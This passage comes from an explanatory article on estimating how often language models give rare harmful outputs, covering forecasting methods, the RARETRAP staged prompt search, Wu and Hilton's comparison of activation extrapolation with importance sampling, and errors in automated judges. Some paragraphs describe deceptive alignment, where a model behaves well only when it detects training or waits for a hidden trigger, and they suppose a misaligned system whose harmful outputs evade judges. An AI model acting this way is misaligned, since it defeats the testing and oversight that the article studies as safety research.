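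Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average and came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

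Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from a model's next-token probabilities, but many other sentences would convey the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched the answers for a keyword that would indicate such information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

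They also forecast the chance that any of n answers fails, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure across many prompts can be high even if each prompt is nearly safe. For example, a million prompts, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, together have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than their test sets, and both always used prompts from the same source. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would extend the line by another factor of a thousand, beyond the range the experiments checked. A line fitted to ten scores also cannot predict failures from a separate group of prompts. If one prompt in a million contained a phrase that always caused a failure, a test set of 1,000 would almost certainly not include one, and the fitted line would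 be the same as if no such prompts existed.

### Searching through prompts in stages

Another approach specifies a distribution of prompts exactly and estimates how often prompts drawn from it cause a failure. RARETRAP, the version in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), starts by drawing 200 numbers from a normal distribution. A fixed formula turns them into 40 tokens, using the embeddings of a second model, the surrogate. The prompts are random strings of tokens, not questions that people would ask. The ten open-weight models in the study answered with greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

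One failure they studied was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computation. RARETRAP reaches it in stages. When OLMo-3-7B served as both the tested model and the surrogate, the calculation was

P(length ≥ 20,000) = P(≥ 479) · P(≥ 992, given ≥ 479) · P(≥ 20,000, given ≥ 992)

= 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385

The algorithm first tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then makes repeated small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting any change that makes the answer shorter than the current threshold. This produces 900 new prompts for the next stage, where the algorithm again keeps the top tenth. The whole calculation used 2,800 answers.

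Plain sampling of 2,800 answers would have found about 11 this long, enough for a relative error of about 30%, so the method gained little here. It gains more at lower probabilities. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, it gave an estimate of 0.03% from 3,700 answers, while plain sampling of the same number would have found about one case. The stages also depend on a score that rises gradually toward the failure, as answer length does. If a failure appears without warning, there are no intermediate thresholds to use.

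Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover, and say that much smaller estimates remain unvalidated. The lowest probability they report is about 2 in 10,000, so the study provides no evidence about one-in-a-million failures.

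The results also depend heavily on the chosen prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% when the model was its own surrogate and 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B was. Eshra and colleagues describe the figures as controlled reference measures, which can be used to compare models on the same prompts but not to estimate how often users will see the failure.

### When nobody can find an example

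Importance sampling and staged searches both need to find at least some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a case where they can't. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code from a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible, so any method that needs an example will estimate that code's probability as zero. But the codes behave like random numbers, so one can estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding an example.

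Testing may also miss a dangerous model. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues that it is in training and behaves well only there. If the clue that triggers bad behaviour is hard to guess, testers may never produce it. ARC proposes defining a very broad distribution of inputs that gives every possible deployment input some probability, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one.

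ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare outputs using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the activations on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would lead to the rare output.

### Testing activation extrapolation

Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. Inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The models always output the most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often they would output a particular token.

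To obtain reference values, the researchers ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The lowest reference values are imprecise because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

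Their main extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations from which it computes the final logits.
2. Shift and rescale the activations so that they have an average of zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target token, and take its direction, d.
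4. Split each recorded vector u into a part a along d and a remainder b, so that u = a + b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different inputs, to make n² synthetic vectors.
6. Report the share of synthetic vectors that would make the model output the target token.

Sorting the a values makes it possible to count the successful combinations without checking all 4.3 billion of them.

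Suppose the target token appears only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme once in 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, the token's probability is 10⁻⁸, so plain sampling would almost certainly miss it. But the 65,536 inputs should include about 6.6 extreme values of a and 6.6 of b. Pairing every value of a with every value of b gives about 43 successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, which is 10⁻⁸.

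The calculation depends on the assumption of independence. The rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still become extreme together. If that happened once in a million inputs in the example, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100. The method also has no advantage over plain sampling if the output depends only on a.

The competing importance sampling methods make inputs more likely if they raise the target token's logit. One adjusts each input token's probability separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, which lets it account for interactions between tokens. Its proposal is

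q(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(z(x)/T),

where P is the original input distribution, z is the target token's logit and T is a constant. This has the same form as the target of RLHF, with the logit as the reward and T in place of β.

To score an estimate p̂ against the reference value p, the researchers used the loss

p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The average losses were:

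| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the target's logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition at every model size. The decomposition's loss grew with the number of layers, while the random walk did best on the largest model. Far more samples helped the decomposition only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. This suggests the assumption of independence was the main problem. The decomposition does have the practical advantage of using the same samples for every target token.

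These losses make all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference values of other tokens, partly because an estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. Someone estimating an unknown probability would not have reference values to fit the formula to. Estimating the probability of a single token is also much simpler than a real safety test, since a filter could block a single dangerous token.

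### Can extrapolation work for realistic outputs?

Despite these results, ARC prefers activation extrapolation and hopes that modelling activations layer by layer will make it more accurate. One reason is that a model can be trained to lower the estimate. Lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to training against the bad cases that the search found, whereas lowering an extrapolated estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search can find.

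Critics doubt that such estimates are possible for realistic outputs. One example is the chance that a chatbot, given ten random dictionary words, writes a reply of at least 100 words that ends with a particular threat. An enormous number of different replies could end that way, each of them unlikely, and no known method adds up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

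Some of the information needed to estimate the probability of a rare output may not be in the model. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. The probability of all three is 8 in a trillion if the properties are independent, but it could be as high as 2 in 10,000 if they tend to occur together. How often they occur together depends on how people write, and the model's activations may not contain that information.

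One reply is that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model has learned about its inputs. A model that planned to misbehave when it saw a certain signal would need some expectation of seeing it, and a method that recovered this expectation would be enough to expose the plan. However, it is unclear how to define or extract what a model has learned in this sense.

Using the estimate in training raises further problems. A model trained to lower the estimate may learn to exploit errors in it, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model. Training also requires specifying input distributions on which the failure has a noticeable probability. If a model misbehaves only after seeing the prime factors of a number too large for present computers to factorise, even a perfect estimate would be so close to zero that training would have almost nothing to reduce.

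The problem may still be tractable. Wu and Hilton's method extracted some information about events that plain sampling would miss, but only for single tokens and very small models. No result so far shows that activation extrapolation outperforms importance sampling on the long, harmful answers that motivate the research.

### What an estimate can certify

Every method for long answers relies on a judge to decide which ones are harmful. If the judge misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, the measured rate is

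p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If the true rate of harmful answers, p, is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of one in 10,000 harmless answers, the measured rate is about one in 10,000, and almost all the flagged answers are harmless. A judge that is 99.99% accurate on harmless text is therefore far too inaccurate to estimate p, unless people check the answers it flags.

With 10,000 samples per request, the same error rate would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge in the 313-request test had a lower error rate, at least on that model's answers. Only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, their rate was at most about 2 in 100,000.

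Importance sampling can magnify the judge's mistakes. In a set of 1,000 samples, one harmless answer with a weight of 1 adds 0.001 to the estimate if the judge flags it. Failures that the judge misses lower the estimate, and more samples do not correct this. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that a judge does not recognise.

An estimate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts of a certain kind. If that kind makes up one query in a million, it adds one failure per 100 million queries. If users share such prompts and they grow to one query in 1,000, that rises to one failure per 100,000, although the model has not changed. Longer conversations add more variation because later prompts depend on the model's earlier answers. Angell and colleagues outline how to include a simulated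 user in the calculation, but they tested only single prompts and models that do not reason at length before answering.

OpenAI has tried to make testing more realistic by running models before release on contexts that resemble real conversations. According to Eshra and colleagues, this measures the rate of undesired behaviour under deployment-like conditions, but becomes less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer. If 100,000 independent simulated conversations contained no failure, and the judge missed none, the 3/n limit would put the failure rate for conversations of that kind below about 3 in 100,000. At a million such conversations a day, that would still allow up to about 30 failures daily.
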